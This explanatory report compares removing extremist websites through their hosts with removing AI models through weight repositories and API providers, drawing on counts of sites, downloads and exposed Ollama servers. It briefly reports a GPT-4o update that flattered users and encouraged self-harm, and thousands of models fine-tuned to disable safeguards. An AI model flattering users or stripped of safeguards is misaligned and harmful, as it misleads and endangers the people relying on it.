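# Taking down extremist websites, AI model weights and model APIs through their hosting providers

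## What a hosting provider can switch off: a website, a weight file, a model behind an API

A hosting provider is a company that stores a customer's files, or runs a customer's programs, on its own servers and connects them to the internet. Almost every website depends on one, including those of terrorist groups and their supporters. Campaigners, police and officials who wanted to take down such a site learned to go to its host, which can act without the owner's consent. It helped that, according to one early report, about 80 percent of some 15,000 extremist websites were on servers in the United States.

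AI models, like websites, sit on servers. A few companies run the most capable models and sell access over the internet, and a few large websites distribute models that anyone may download. Whether a request to a host could remove a dangerous model, as it could an extremist website, depends largely on what the host holds. The host may have the only copy, one copy among thousands, or just the machines on which a customer runs their own copy.

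In a takedown, a company that hosts or carries material removes or disconnects it. Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, in *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, interviewed 24 people who do this work for takedown firms, companies that had been impersonated, service providers and the British police. They describe several methods: the host removes the site, the owner of a hacked machine deletes the offending pages, a registrar suspends the site's domain name, or police seize the server. Most takedowns start with a notice, which is only a request. Courts, and in some countries the police, can also issue orders.

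Removed material often reappears elsewhere. Nearly all the interviewees used the term "whack-a-mole" for this displacement, in which material or its users move to another host, platform or country. New phishing sites, the fake bank pages that collect passwords, appeared within minutes or hours. Displacement is harder when the activity has to pass through a chokepoint, which is a company or jurisdiction that handles so much of the activity that action there can stop or slow all of it.

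### The companies behind a web address

Someone who types example.com into a browser relies on several companies. The site's owner registered the name through a domain registrar, which got it from a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com. The owner also told the registrar which name servers to use. Name servers connect the name to an IP address, the string of numbers that locates a server on the internet. The browser gets the IP address from the name servers and asks the server at that address for the page. That server normally belongs to the hosting provider.

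Registrars and registries control only a website's domain name. Tucows, a registrar, explains in *The Power of a Registrar* that its one tool is to stop a name from working. The files stay online, and a visitor who knows the IP address can still reach them. ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, points out that suspending a name disables every page under it, as well as the email. In July 2020 the operator of India's national registry disabled the names of youth groups that were campaigning against a change to environmental law. The organisers lost their websites and their email. A VPN can get around blocks imposed by a local network, but it did not help here because the name itself had stopped working.

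A hosting provider can delete the files, or block access to one page and leave the rest online. Cloudflare, an American company that sells several of these services, commits in *Our approach to abuse* to doing this with material it hosts that breaks its rules. This takes the material offline, in Cloudflare's words, "at least until it is republished elsewhere".

Most complaints to Cloudflare concern its content delivery network, or CDN, which stands between a site and its visitors, passes on copies of the pages and shields the site from attack. Public records show the CDN's IP address in place of the host's, so people who look up a site often write to the CDN first. Cloudflare replies that it cannot remove what it does not host, forwards the complaint to the site's operator and host, and gives the host the IP address where the material sits. Critics think this understates Cloudflare's role.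 ADL, an American group that monitors extremism, argues that the shield keeps sites online through attacks that would otherwise take them down.

Both descriptions are accurate. The attacks are mostly distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a server with requests until it stops responding. A CDN that drops a customer leaves the customer exposed to attack but deletes nothing. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, conceded this after dropping the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017. *Back to the Future?* (Conway and Looney, 2021) recounts his warning that sites that need this protection often go offline without it, and that a small number of companies might soon decide what could appear online.

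Network carriers, the lowest layer, move traffic and rarely concern themselves with what a site contains. An exception came in 2022, when a campaign against the harassment forum Kiwi Farms reached every layer, as *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) documents. Cloudflare withdrew its protection on 3 September, and DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, suspended its own two days later. On 15 September another protection firm, DiamWall, and the provider of the forum's .top domain also dropped it. From 23 October several carriers, including Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Zayo, intermittently refused to announce routes to the forum or discarded traffic bound for it. Those four are among the world's roughly 15 Tier-1 carriers, which are at the top of the hierarchy of networks that make up the internet.

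The forum got around this apparent chokepoint by routing through other carriers. Its operators controlled the content and the databases, so they could back up everything and restore it on new machines. The owner also set about building defences to replace Cloudflare's, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. According to ADL's *Bad Gateway*, a site that loses a provider must replace the service or close. An operator with a backup and some persistence can usually keep looking for a replacement.

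### The size of a weight file

A stored AI model is also a file or set of files. Its weights are numbers learned in training, and they are enough to run the model with ordinary software. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from a repository such as Hugging Face, ModelScope or Civitai. The repository can delete weights from its servers just as a web host can delete pages, but copies that people have already downloaded survive.

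The size of the file follows from simple multiplication. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) takes a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, also called parameters. At the usual precision each one occupies 2 bytes:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB

Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file from 140 GB to 35 GB. At 1 gigabit per second, the larger file takes a little under 19 minutes to download and the smaller one takes less than five.

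The largest models take longer to download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the Chinese model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes, or roughly three hours on the same connection. Kimi K3 was the world's largest open-weight model when its weights were posted on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Leung (2026) in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Three hours is still little time to notice a dangerous release, decide it must come down and persuade a repository to remove it.

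Running the model is harder than downloading the file. An H100, a processor that data centres commonly use for AI, has 80 GB of memory, so the 140 GB version of Meta's model needs two of them. Compressing the weights reduces the memory needed. vLLM's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a guide for a free program that runs models, includes a set-up with four 32 GB Intel cards. Their combined 128 GB is too little for the full file, so the program rounds the weights to 8 bits as it loads them. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* offers a version of Kimi K3 with most of the weights compressed to 2.5 bits, which fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors. Few people own such a server, but many can rent one, so a hosting provider with no control over the file may still have some control over the machine that runs it.

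Third parties can also alter the weights by training a model further, which produces a fine-tuned variant. Many people distribute their variants as small add-on files. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone who asks a repository to remove a model may therefore have to ask about its fine-tuned variants as well.

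### A model that stays on the provider's machines

Many users never have a copy of the weight file. They send requests to an API endpoint, a network address for a model running on the provider's machines, and receive only the model's replies. Cutting off a user stops further replies but cannot withdraw those already sent.

The provider of a model behind an API has far more control than a web host. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight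 model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Who can switch off an endpoint depends on who runs the model and what rights they have to the weights. In the simplest arrangement, a developer serves its own closed model, as Anthropic does with Claude. Because the developer keeps the weights private, a customer whose account it closes cannot take the model to another host, and nobody outside the company can use the model once the developer retires it. Theft of the weights would be an exception, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case up to December 2025.

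A cloud company may instead serve another developer's open-weight model. *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), a February announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced endpoints for models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. AWS can close those endpoints or bar a customer from them. The developers have no technical means of doing either, because AWS runs its own copy. AWS cannot stop a competitor from offering the same model, so a customer who loses access can look for another seller.

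The customer can also rent bare machines and use vLLM or a similar program to run a downloaded model on them, at an endpoint the customer controls. The cloud company then supplies only the machines. It can shut them down or close the account, but it does not ordinarily handle the requests as a model provider would, so it has less information from which to recognise misuse. A customer who has kept the weights can start again on other machines, much as the operators of Kiwi Farms restored their forum from a backup.

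Some commercial offerings fall between these arrangements. Anthropic sells closed models through AWS as well as directly, and Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complains that for some of these models, once a customer's account has opted in, prompts and outputs go to Anthropic for 30 days. The cloud company hosts the service, but the developer can also look for abuse, so a request to cut off a user might reasonably go to either.

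Displacement can weaken even the tightest of these controls, because a banned user can switch to a different model. How much the user loses depends on the gap between closed models and downloadable ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own tests from August 2025, in which gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical and troubleshooting knowledge relevant to biological weapons. By that measure, a banned user would have lost very little by switching to the open model at the time. The gap may well be wider for other tasks.

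### An audience and a tool

A website has to stay at an address its readers can find, or direct them to a new one each time it moves. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist-Operated Websites* put the traffic of 33 prominent sites at 1.54 million visits a month in 2021–22. One site run by supporters of Islamic State had a "Find Us" page to help visitors follow it, but people trying to remove the site could read that page too. Conway and Looney judge that sites that are hard to find are severely disadvantaged, even when their files still exist.

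A downloaded model can run on a computer with no internet connection, so no registrar, CDN or carrier can stop its use by withdrawing service. The developer also cannot monitor how it is used. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests looking at indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar models behind APIs or altered versions that people post publicly, but acknowledges that this does not fully replace direct monitoring. Website takedown methods apply better to models whose users still depend on someone else's computer.

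The other difference is what the material does. An extremist site carries messages, and its influence depends heavily on how many people read them, so a takedown that drives away most readers has achieved something even if the site survives. A model performs tasks for whoever runs it, so a private copy is as useful to its owner after a takedown as before, even if everyone else loses access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from a repository still puts a significant barrier in front of casual users. For some harms, those users may account for much of the damage. Modified open-weight image models, for instance, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. The barrier matters much less when the fear is that one skilled group will build a weapon.

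## Finding the hosts of extremist websites: the 80 percent figure and later counts

To take down a website, campaigners first have to find out which company hosts it and which country's laws apply to that company. If about 80 percent of some 15,000 terrorist-supporting sites really were on servers in the United States, American law applied to the hosts of about 12,000 of them.

The claim's first statement, date and method cannot be traced. Raphael Cohen-Almagor, a professor of politics at the University of Hull, has written at length about companies that host terrorist sites, but neither figure appears in two of his later works. *Jihad online* (2017), which updates a 2012 paper, names individual hosts but does not estimate a total or a US share. *Jihad on the information Superhighway* (2017) deals mainly with what jihadists do online. The 80 percent figure is best treated as an estimate,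 because nobody can check the count without a list of the sites or an account of how someone located them.

Smaller counts make a high US share plausible. Israel National News reported that Palestinian Islamic Jihad ran three main websites, with hosts in Iran, Colorado and Maryland. *Jihad online* reproduces a list, published by an Israeli research centre in 2013, of the companies serving eight sites linked to Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and armed group. Even with a full list of hosts, the US share depends on how sites that use companies in more than one country are counted. Seven of the eight sites (88 percent) used an American company, but two of those seven also used a British or French company, so five of the eight (63 percent) relied on American companies alone.

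### What counts as an extremist site

Published counts of extremist websites vary widely. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation that tracks online hate as well as terrorism, put the number at about 6,000. Gabriel Weimann, a communication scholar at the University of Haifa, put it at about 4,800. Fox News' *Al Qaeda Use of the Web Spreading at an Alarming Rate* (2015) reported a Saudi specialist's estimate that al-Qaeda alone was present on 5,600 to 17,000 sites. Tech Against Terrorism's *The Threat of Terrorist and Violent Extremist-Operated Websites* (2022) identified 198, including the 33 prominent ones whose traffic it measured. Tech Against Terrorism has since raised its total to more than 300.

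Most of the difference between the older counts and the newer ones probably comes from definitions, though extremists also moved much of their activity to social media in between. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Terrorists Increasingly Turn to the Internet*, Weimann said he counted only organisations on the US State Department's terrorism list. Whether a designated organisation runs a site is a fairly clear test. A "supporting" site could also be a fan's blog, a cleric's home page or a forum where a few members praise attacks.

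A loose definition of an extremist website can include sites with very little connection to terrorism. Hackers from the Anonymous movement once published a list of "pro-Isis" websites and the companies hosting them. According to International Business Times UK's *Anonymous exposes US and UK companies hosting pro-Isis websites*, many of the sites had no apparent affiliation with jihadist groups. One site was linked to Isis through a Twitter profile that shared its name and expressed support for the group.

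Researchers can avoid some of this by publishing their criteria. Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2021), in *No Calm in The Storm*, studied QAnon, an American far-right conspiracy theory whose followers joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They counted a website if it met any of these conditions:

- it had a QAnon banner on its home page
- it had forums for promoting and discussing the theory
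- it stored the posts of "Q", the anonymous figure at the centre of the movement
- it sold QAnon merchandise
- it was a social network for QAnon followers

To find QAnon sites, the researchers started from 8kun and Voat, two forums popular with QAnon followers, and looked for websites that exchanged links with them. They found 180, of which 88 were about QAnon. With the two forums, that made 90 known sites, which exchanged links with about 3,000 others. The researchers ranked these others by how much their links overlapped with those of the known sites, then checked the 600 closest matches by hand. The final list had 324 sites. The method would miss a QAnon site that exchanged no links with the others, but another team could repeat it.

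Some totals also mix websites with single pages. *Examining Online Migration* (2022), from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, reports that by June 2022 a Tech Against Terrorism system had alerted 70 platforms to almost 18,000 URLs, or web addresses, containing terrorist content. Another Tech Against Terrorism report identified 198 terrorist-operated sites that same year. A propaganda video on an ordinary file-sharing service would add to the count of URLs but not to the count of extremist websites. Counting URLs could easily produce a total of 15,000, but there is no way to tell whether that figure was reached this way.

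Dead sites also complicate the counts. Al-Hadj (2010), of the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), an American group that monitors extremist media, told a congressional subcommittee in *U.S. Strategy for Countering Jihadist Websites* that new jihadist sites appeared every day while others closed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists and Internet* adds that hoax sites and frequent outages made monitoring harder. An investigation described in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Active Cyber Jihad Web Properties* (2022) found 544 additional domains with possible connections to known jihadist sites, but only 67 had live content that looked similar. Counting every domain would give a total about eight times as large as counting only those 67.

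### Where a site is

The usual way to find a host is to look up the site's IP address in public records, which show which network the address belongs to and which company runs it. Separate databases estimate where the machine is. The company and the machine may be in different countries, since an American firm can run a data centre in Frankfurt.

The investigators in CircleID traced their original list of jihadist domains to 228 IP addresses and counted them by the location of the machines. Most were in the United States, followed by the Netherlands, Germany, the UK and Denmark. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the nationality of the hosting company, so a site on an American company's server in Europe counts as American.

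In *U.S. Strategy for Countering Jihadist Websites*, McNeal (2010) explained to the same subcommittee as Al-Hadj that US sanctions rules covered companies organised under American law as well as internet providers physically in the country. A count based only on server location would therefore leave out some sites that American officials could act against.

Both methods can misidentify the host when a CDN hides its address. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Hosting Companies Are Most Popular Among Pirate Sites* (2019) describes a German analysis of the 5,000 domains that drew the most copyright complaints to Google. Of the 3,645 that were still active, 41.9 percent, or about 1,530, used Cloudflare. For a site behind Cloudflare's CDN, a lookup returns Cloudflare, an American company, even if the files are in Russia or Malaysia.

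This leaves a wide margin of error. If a survey of 100 sites traces 80 to American addresses, and 40 of those addresses belong to a CDN, the number of sites with an American host could be anything from 40 to 80. This problem affects counts of extremist sites. MEMRI's *Cloudflare, U.S.-Based Leading Reverse Proxy Service, Favored by Leading Neo-Nazis* refers to a 2018 MEMRI study that found Cloudflare had served nearly every major jihadi organisation.

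### Extremist sites compared with the rest of the web

A US share of 80 percent would not by itself mean that extremists preferred American hosts, because much of the ordinary web was in the United States too. The way to check is to divide one share by the other:

US share of extremist sites ÷ US share of all sites

A result of 1 would mean that extremists used American hosts about as much as everyone else did, and a result of 2 would mean twice as much.

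There is no ready figure for the US share of all web hosting around 2010, when Congress was discussing these sites. Zembruzki and colleagues noted in 2021 that research on internet concentration had mostly neglected hosting. Their measurements give a lower limit for the US share from 2017 to 2021. Using data from one day in each year, they matched up to 150 million domains, under as many as 19 endings, to their hosting companies. Five American companies hosted more than a third of the domains. Smaller American companies hosted some of the rest, so the full US share must have been higher.

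The table shows what the 80 percent figure would mean under different assumptions about the web as a whole.

| Assumed US share of all sites | US-hosted sites expected among 15,000 | 80 percent ÷ assumed share |
|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 5,000 | 2.4 |
| 50 percent | 7,500 | 1.6 |
| 65 percent | 9,750 | 1.2 |
| 80 percent | 12,000 | 1.0 |

If the US share was already at least a third at the time of the 80 percent claim, extremist sites were at most about 2.4 times as concentrated in the United States as other sites, and probably less. The comparison is rough because the measurements came years later and concern the nationality of companies, while the original claim was about servers.

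Most of the leading pirate sites also appeared to have American hosts, according to TorrentFreak, even though their owners had good reason to avoid American copyright law. The most likely explanation for both extremist and pirate sites is that their owners bought hosting from the same companies as everyone else.

That would have been convenient for campaigners, but it also suggests that many extremists had no special need for an American host and could leave if they had to. McNeal testified that the main site of Palestinian Islamic Jihad moved to providers overseas after a campaign to shame the American companies serving it, and that it was still operating in 2010. A move like this lowers the US share without removing anything from the internet.

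### One country or a few companies

Hosting many sites in one country puts them under one legal system, but somebody still has to deal with each host. For example, the list gives a different company for each of the seven Hezbollah sites with American providers. MEMRI had to approach 50 providers in its own 2007 campaign.

When a few companies host most of the sites, by contrast, a few decisions can affect them all, whatever country the companies are in. The QAnon study allows a simple calculation. Hanley and colleagues found the 324 sites at 75 providers. Automattic, the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, had 58 of them, Google had 53 and Cloudflare had 39:

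58 + 53 + 39 = 150 sites

150 ÷ 324 = 46 percent

(These are the paper's counts. Some of its percentages do not match them: it gives Cloudflare 17.9 percent of the sites, for example, which is Automattic's share.)

A campaigner could therefore have reported almost half of the sites by contacting three companies. The other 174 were spread over 72 providers, an average of fewer than three each, so reporting them would have taken far more work. Some of Cloudflare's 39 sites may have had another host behind the CDN, which would have made them harder to deal with. Without Cloudflare, the top two companies had 111 sites, or 34 percent.

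Market share can also be a poor guide to a host's importance to a movement, because a small company may accept customers whom others have refused. Vanwatech, a little-known firm in Washington state, was the fifth-largest host of QAnon sites, with only 11 of them. But it had taken on 8kun, the forum where Q posted, after Cloudflare dropped the forum under its earlier name, 8chan.

Concentration by company can change without changing concentration by country. Zembruzki and colleagues found that about 17 million domains moved from Cloudflare to Google between 2020 and 2021 because of a single policy change at Cloudflare. Cloudflare fell from 37.1 million domains to 10.9 million, and Google rose from 9.7 million to 36 million. The move reversed their ranking but did not change the US share, because both companies are American. It also had almost no effect on what people read, since all 17 million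 domains led to the same placeholder page.

Outside the United States, local companies often dominate web hosting. Zembruzki and colleagues found that national hosting firms served most sites under national domain endings such as Germany's .de, and that German firms had a notable presence in Austria and Switzerland, where many customers speak German. Most of the popular sites under Russia's endings had Russian hosts. The websites of a movement with a German or Russian audience could easily be concentrated in a country where American officials have little influence. Campaigners would need to know which local companies hosted them, just as anyone trying to remove an AI model needs to know which few repositories distribute it.

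### The sites that supply the others

Several people who wanted to shut down jihadist websites argued that the total hardly mattered, because most sites copied their material from a few others. Representative Brad Sherman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *U.S. Strategy for Countering Jihadist Web Sites* (2010), said there that the sites tended to get their content from "5 or 10 or 15 providers". Al-Hadj put the number of original sources at a few hundred or perhaps fewer, and thought the rest would "dry up" without them. McNeal spoke of other sites repeating stories and videos from a small core of forums with close ties to al-Qaeda.

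The American Interest's *Crash Their Comms* (2015) similarly divides jihadist sites into official sites, would-be official sites and mirrors that only repost material. Cohen-Almagor also cites the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer's distinction between "mother sites", whose operators get material directly from ideologues or fighters, and message boards where sympathisers discuss it.

The guesses range widely, from 15 sources (0.1 percent of 15,000 sites) to 300 (2 percent). Even 300 would be a much more manageable target than 12,000 American-hosted sites.

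If the argument is right, the location of the source sites matters much more than the location of the average site. Al-Hadj told the subcommittee that fewer than ten highly dangerous jihadist sites remained and that "very few important" ones had American hosts. Both his account and the 80 percent figure could be true if the United States hosted thousands of copies while nearly all the original material came from servers abroad.

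It is hard to know how long that situation lasted, or whether it depended mainly on what MEMRI considered important. TheBlaze's *Are American Web Hosting Companies Protecting the Most Active Al Qaeda Websites* (2012) drew on a newer report in which MEMRI again found extremist sites with American hosts. Washington Guardian (2013) reported that MEMRI was still briefing lawmakers about terrorists' use of American servers.

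The best evidence that a source site matters comes from QAnon. Q posted on 8chan and later on 8kun, and 29 of the 324 sites existed mainly to archive those posts. When Cloudflare dropped 8chan in August 2019, after a mass shooting in El Paso, QAnon sites suffered their largest fall in Alexa's web traffic rankings. They did not recover until the forum returned as 8kun with Vanwatech's help. The fall may have happened because the archives had no new posts from Q to add. However, Hanley and colleagues did not test for causes, and revulsion at the shooting could also have driven readers away.

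Shutting down a source is less effective against material that has already spread. At the 2010 hearing, Christopher Boucek of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described a YouTube channel that presented itself as the media arm of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. He said its videos had already been copied to many other sites, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs transcript. A list of extremist websites might omit YouTube, even when material first appears there.

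An earlier case shows that there may be little time to take down a site before its material spreads. In May 2004 a website linked to a terrorist group posted a video of the beheading of Nicholas Berg, an American kidnapped in Iraq. Illinois Times reported that the Malaysian government forced the site's host, a Malaysian company, to shut it down within hours. People still downloaded the video millions of times, according to Cohen-Almagor, and other groups imitated the killing.

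## Finding the hosts of model weights and model APIs

To take down an AI model, a campaigner would also need to know its host and the host's country. Most published figures on AI do not give either directly, because they sort models by the developer's nationality. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, counts as Chinese even when an American repository hosts the files or an American firm runs its own copy.

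### One repository with three million models

Hugging Face, the largest repository, held more than 3 million public models in late November 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The number had grown from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技.

A single company can delete any of 3 million models. This is far more concentrated than the hosting of the QAnon sites, where the three largest providers hosted less than half of the sites.

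Hugging Face's nationality is less clear. Its founders are French, but according to Contrary Research, an early investor's start-up programme helped them establish a US presence. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of who makes and uses open language models, lists the company among European developers. This matters less for a takedown than it might seem, because American and European authorities both have a Hugging Face office they can approach.

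Hugging Face's count of its own models cannot show what share of all open-weight models it holds. Several other channels distribute weights:

- ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba, is the main Chinese alternative. Lambert and Brand accept that meaningful traffic may pass through it, but they did not measure it.
- Civitai, an American site, specialises in image models and the small add-on files that modify them.
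- GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, is mainly for program code. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MB, so projects there often link to weights stored elsewhere.
- Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, downloads ready-to-run versions from its own library.
- Peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent have no central host, because users pass pieces of the file to one another. The French developer Mistral released a model this way in 2023, by posting a link.

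Hugging Face is therefore the obvious first company to contact, but a model that disappears from it may still be available from several others.

### The most downloaded models

Most models on Hugging Face attract almost no interest. 腾讯科技 reports that 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads:

2.96 million × 1.5 percent = about 44,400 models

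Downloads are concentrated even among popular models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8 percent of the group's downloads, and the top 100 had 53.4 percent.

Few campaigners would want to remove the most downloaded models, however. The top one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search text by meaning. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. According to 腾讯科技, among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of lifetime downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. The most capable open-weight models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, are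 in the latter group. Because popularity is a poor guide, campaigners would have to choose their targets by testing what models can do.

Automated software inflates many of the download figures. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, give the example of vLLM. The program's automatic tests keep downloading a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. To limit this effect, the researchers counted at most one download of a model per user per day. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, although they filtered out unusual spikes in their older data. If an automatic test fetched a model 100 times a day for 30 days, the two definitions would give very different results:

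100 × 30 = 3,000 downloads, counting every request

1 × 30 = 30 downloads, counting one per user per day

Private copies cause the opposite error. A company may download a model once, keep it on its own machines and use it to serve millions of customers, but either method would record only one download.

Even Hugging Face appears to have misread one of these figures. In a March review, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues, that percentage is the combined share of 2,875 models, about 14 times as many, each of which was in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks.

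### Developers and repackagers

A campaigner could also approach the developers, who can withdraw their own models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* attributes 80.22 percent of downloads to models from only 50 companies, groups and individuals.

Longpre and colleagues looked separately at models created between August 2024 and August 2025, which reduces the influence of old models that software downloads automatically. By their figures, nine accounts had 51 percent of the downloads. The largest was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek and 4.6 percent for Qwen. Lmstudio-community repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers. Together with two similar accounts, it had more than 22 percent of the downloads.

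A model is harder for its developer to withdraw once others have repackaged it. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face had 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a file format suited to ordinary computers. Alibaba had published 54 of them, or 0.2 percent. If it deleted everything under its account, the other 28,477 would remain.

Fine-tuned variants and other derivatives add many more. 凤凰网 puts the number built on Qwen at more than 170,000. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 by a narrow definition and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

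The tags that record a model's parent are a weak basis for a takedown list. Lambert and Brand used this field on each model's page to find derivatives. This kind of search would miss any variant with no parent listed, even a close copy. Hugging Face could delete all the known variants without contacting anyone else, but someone would have to identify the unlabelled ones before it could delete those too.

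### The rise of Chinese developers

Chinese developers now lead American ones by every recent count of open-weight models, although the size of the lead depends on what the researchers included. Longpre and colleagues gave China 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and the United States 15.8 percent. But 57.6 percent of downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups. Leaving those out more than doubles China's share:

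17.1 ÷ (100 − 57.6) = 40 percent

Hugging Face reported a similar figure, 41 percent, in March 2026. It may have used a similar method.

Lambert and Brand's figure is higher because they tracked only about 1,500 leading language models and left out the image and search models that make up much of the repository's traffic. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion downloads up to March 2026, American models had 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models were ahead, with a total of 177 million downloads to 97 million for Chinese models.

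*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a similar result when it examined which models researchers actually used in their studies. Among papers that used a single model family, Chinese developers supplied 60.5 percent of the open-weight models.

| Count | What it covers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models up to a year old, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17 percent |
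| The same, without models that have no national base | As above | 40 percent |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year before March 2026 | 41 percent |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56 percent |
| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Open-weight models in papers that used one model family | 60.5 percent |

China's lead in language model downloads comes mostly from one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen family had 942 million downloads by March 2026, 82 percent of the Chinese total and 46 percent of the worldwide total. Meta's Llama family was second, with 476 million. Together, Alibaba and Meta had about 70 percent of downloads worldwide.

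All of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted came from Hugging Face, including 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Hugging Face has a US presence, so American officials might be able to stop it from distributing Qwen. But the downloads could then move to ModelScope, which is largely outside the reach of American law. Officials would have much less influence there because Alibaba owns both ModelScope and Qwen.

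### Companies that sell access through an API

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to closed models that they run themselves. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba sell access to models whose weights they publish. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI all sell access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, alongside the cloud company's own.

Smaller firms, such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and DeepInfra, specialise in running open-weight models for customers. Resellers such as OpenRouter give customers one account for many models and pass each request to a company that runs the chosen model. A reseller can drop a model from its list, but the companies that run the model can still sell access directly.

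Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies. Their shares of the cloud market include storage, databases and ordinary websites, so those shares are a poor measure of how much AI use each company could cut off.

The division between closed and open-weight models is better documented. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which closed models accounted for 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue. If that were still true, a handful of developers could cut off most users. But the balance may be changing. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open-weight models handled almost a third of the AI requests on Vercel, an American web-hosting platform, in June 2026. Around that time, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all from Chinese developers, and a Claude model was seventh.

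OpenRouter's rankings probably exaggerate the shift. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are limited, and because the figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. Someone who wants only Claude can buy access from Anthropic and never appear in OpenRouter's statistics.

The rankings are more useful as evidence of how quickly customers change models, which means that a list of the main models to cut off could be out of date within weeks. Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's monthly figures for the ten most used open models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes and generates). Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2 percent by January. Chinese developers' combined share rose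 from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in 14 months.

These figures are again for developers and do not show whose machines ran the models. An American firm may well have run many of the Chinese ones.

The control that closed models offer over any given ability may not last long. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face found in its autumn review that leading open models matched the best closed models' scores on some tests two to five months later.

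### Models on other people's machines

Some people who run downloaded models leave their machines open to the internet, which gives researchers a way to count them.

*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for computers running Ollama, which by default answers only requests from the same machine. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anybody who finds the address may then be able to use the model at the owner's expense.

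In 293 days of scanning, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts, in 130 countries and on 4,032 networks. Far fewer were probably online at once. The scans averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so if they ran daily, no more than that many hosts were visible on an average day. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once. A core of about 23,000, or 13 percent, accounted for nearly 76 percent of the observations.

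Just over 30 percent of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The United States, Germany, France and South Korea were also among the countries with the most hosts. Beijing had 30 percent of the Chinese hosts, and Virginia, where many cloud companies have data centres, had 18 percent of the American ones.

Large cloud companies ran the networks behind 32 percent of the hosts, or about 56,000 machines. A complaint to one of them could work much like a complaint about a website. Another 32 percent were on telephone and home internet networks. An internet provider could disconnect a household, but it does not control the household's computer or the model on it.

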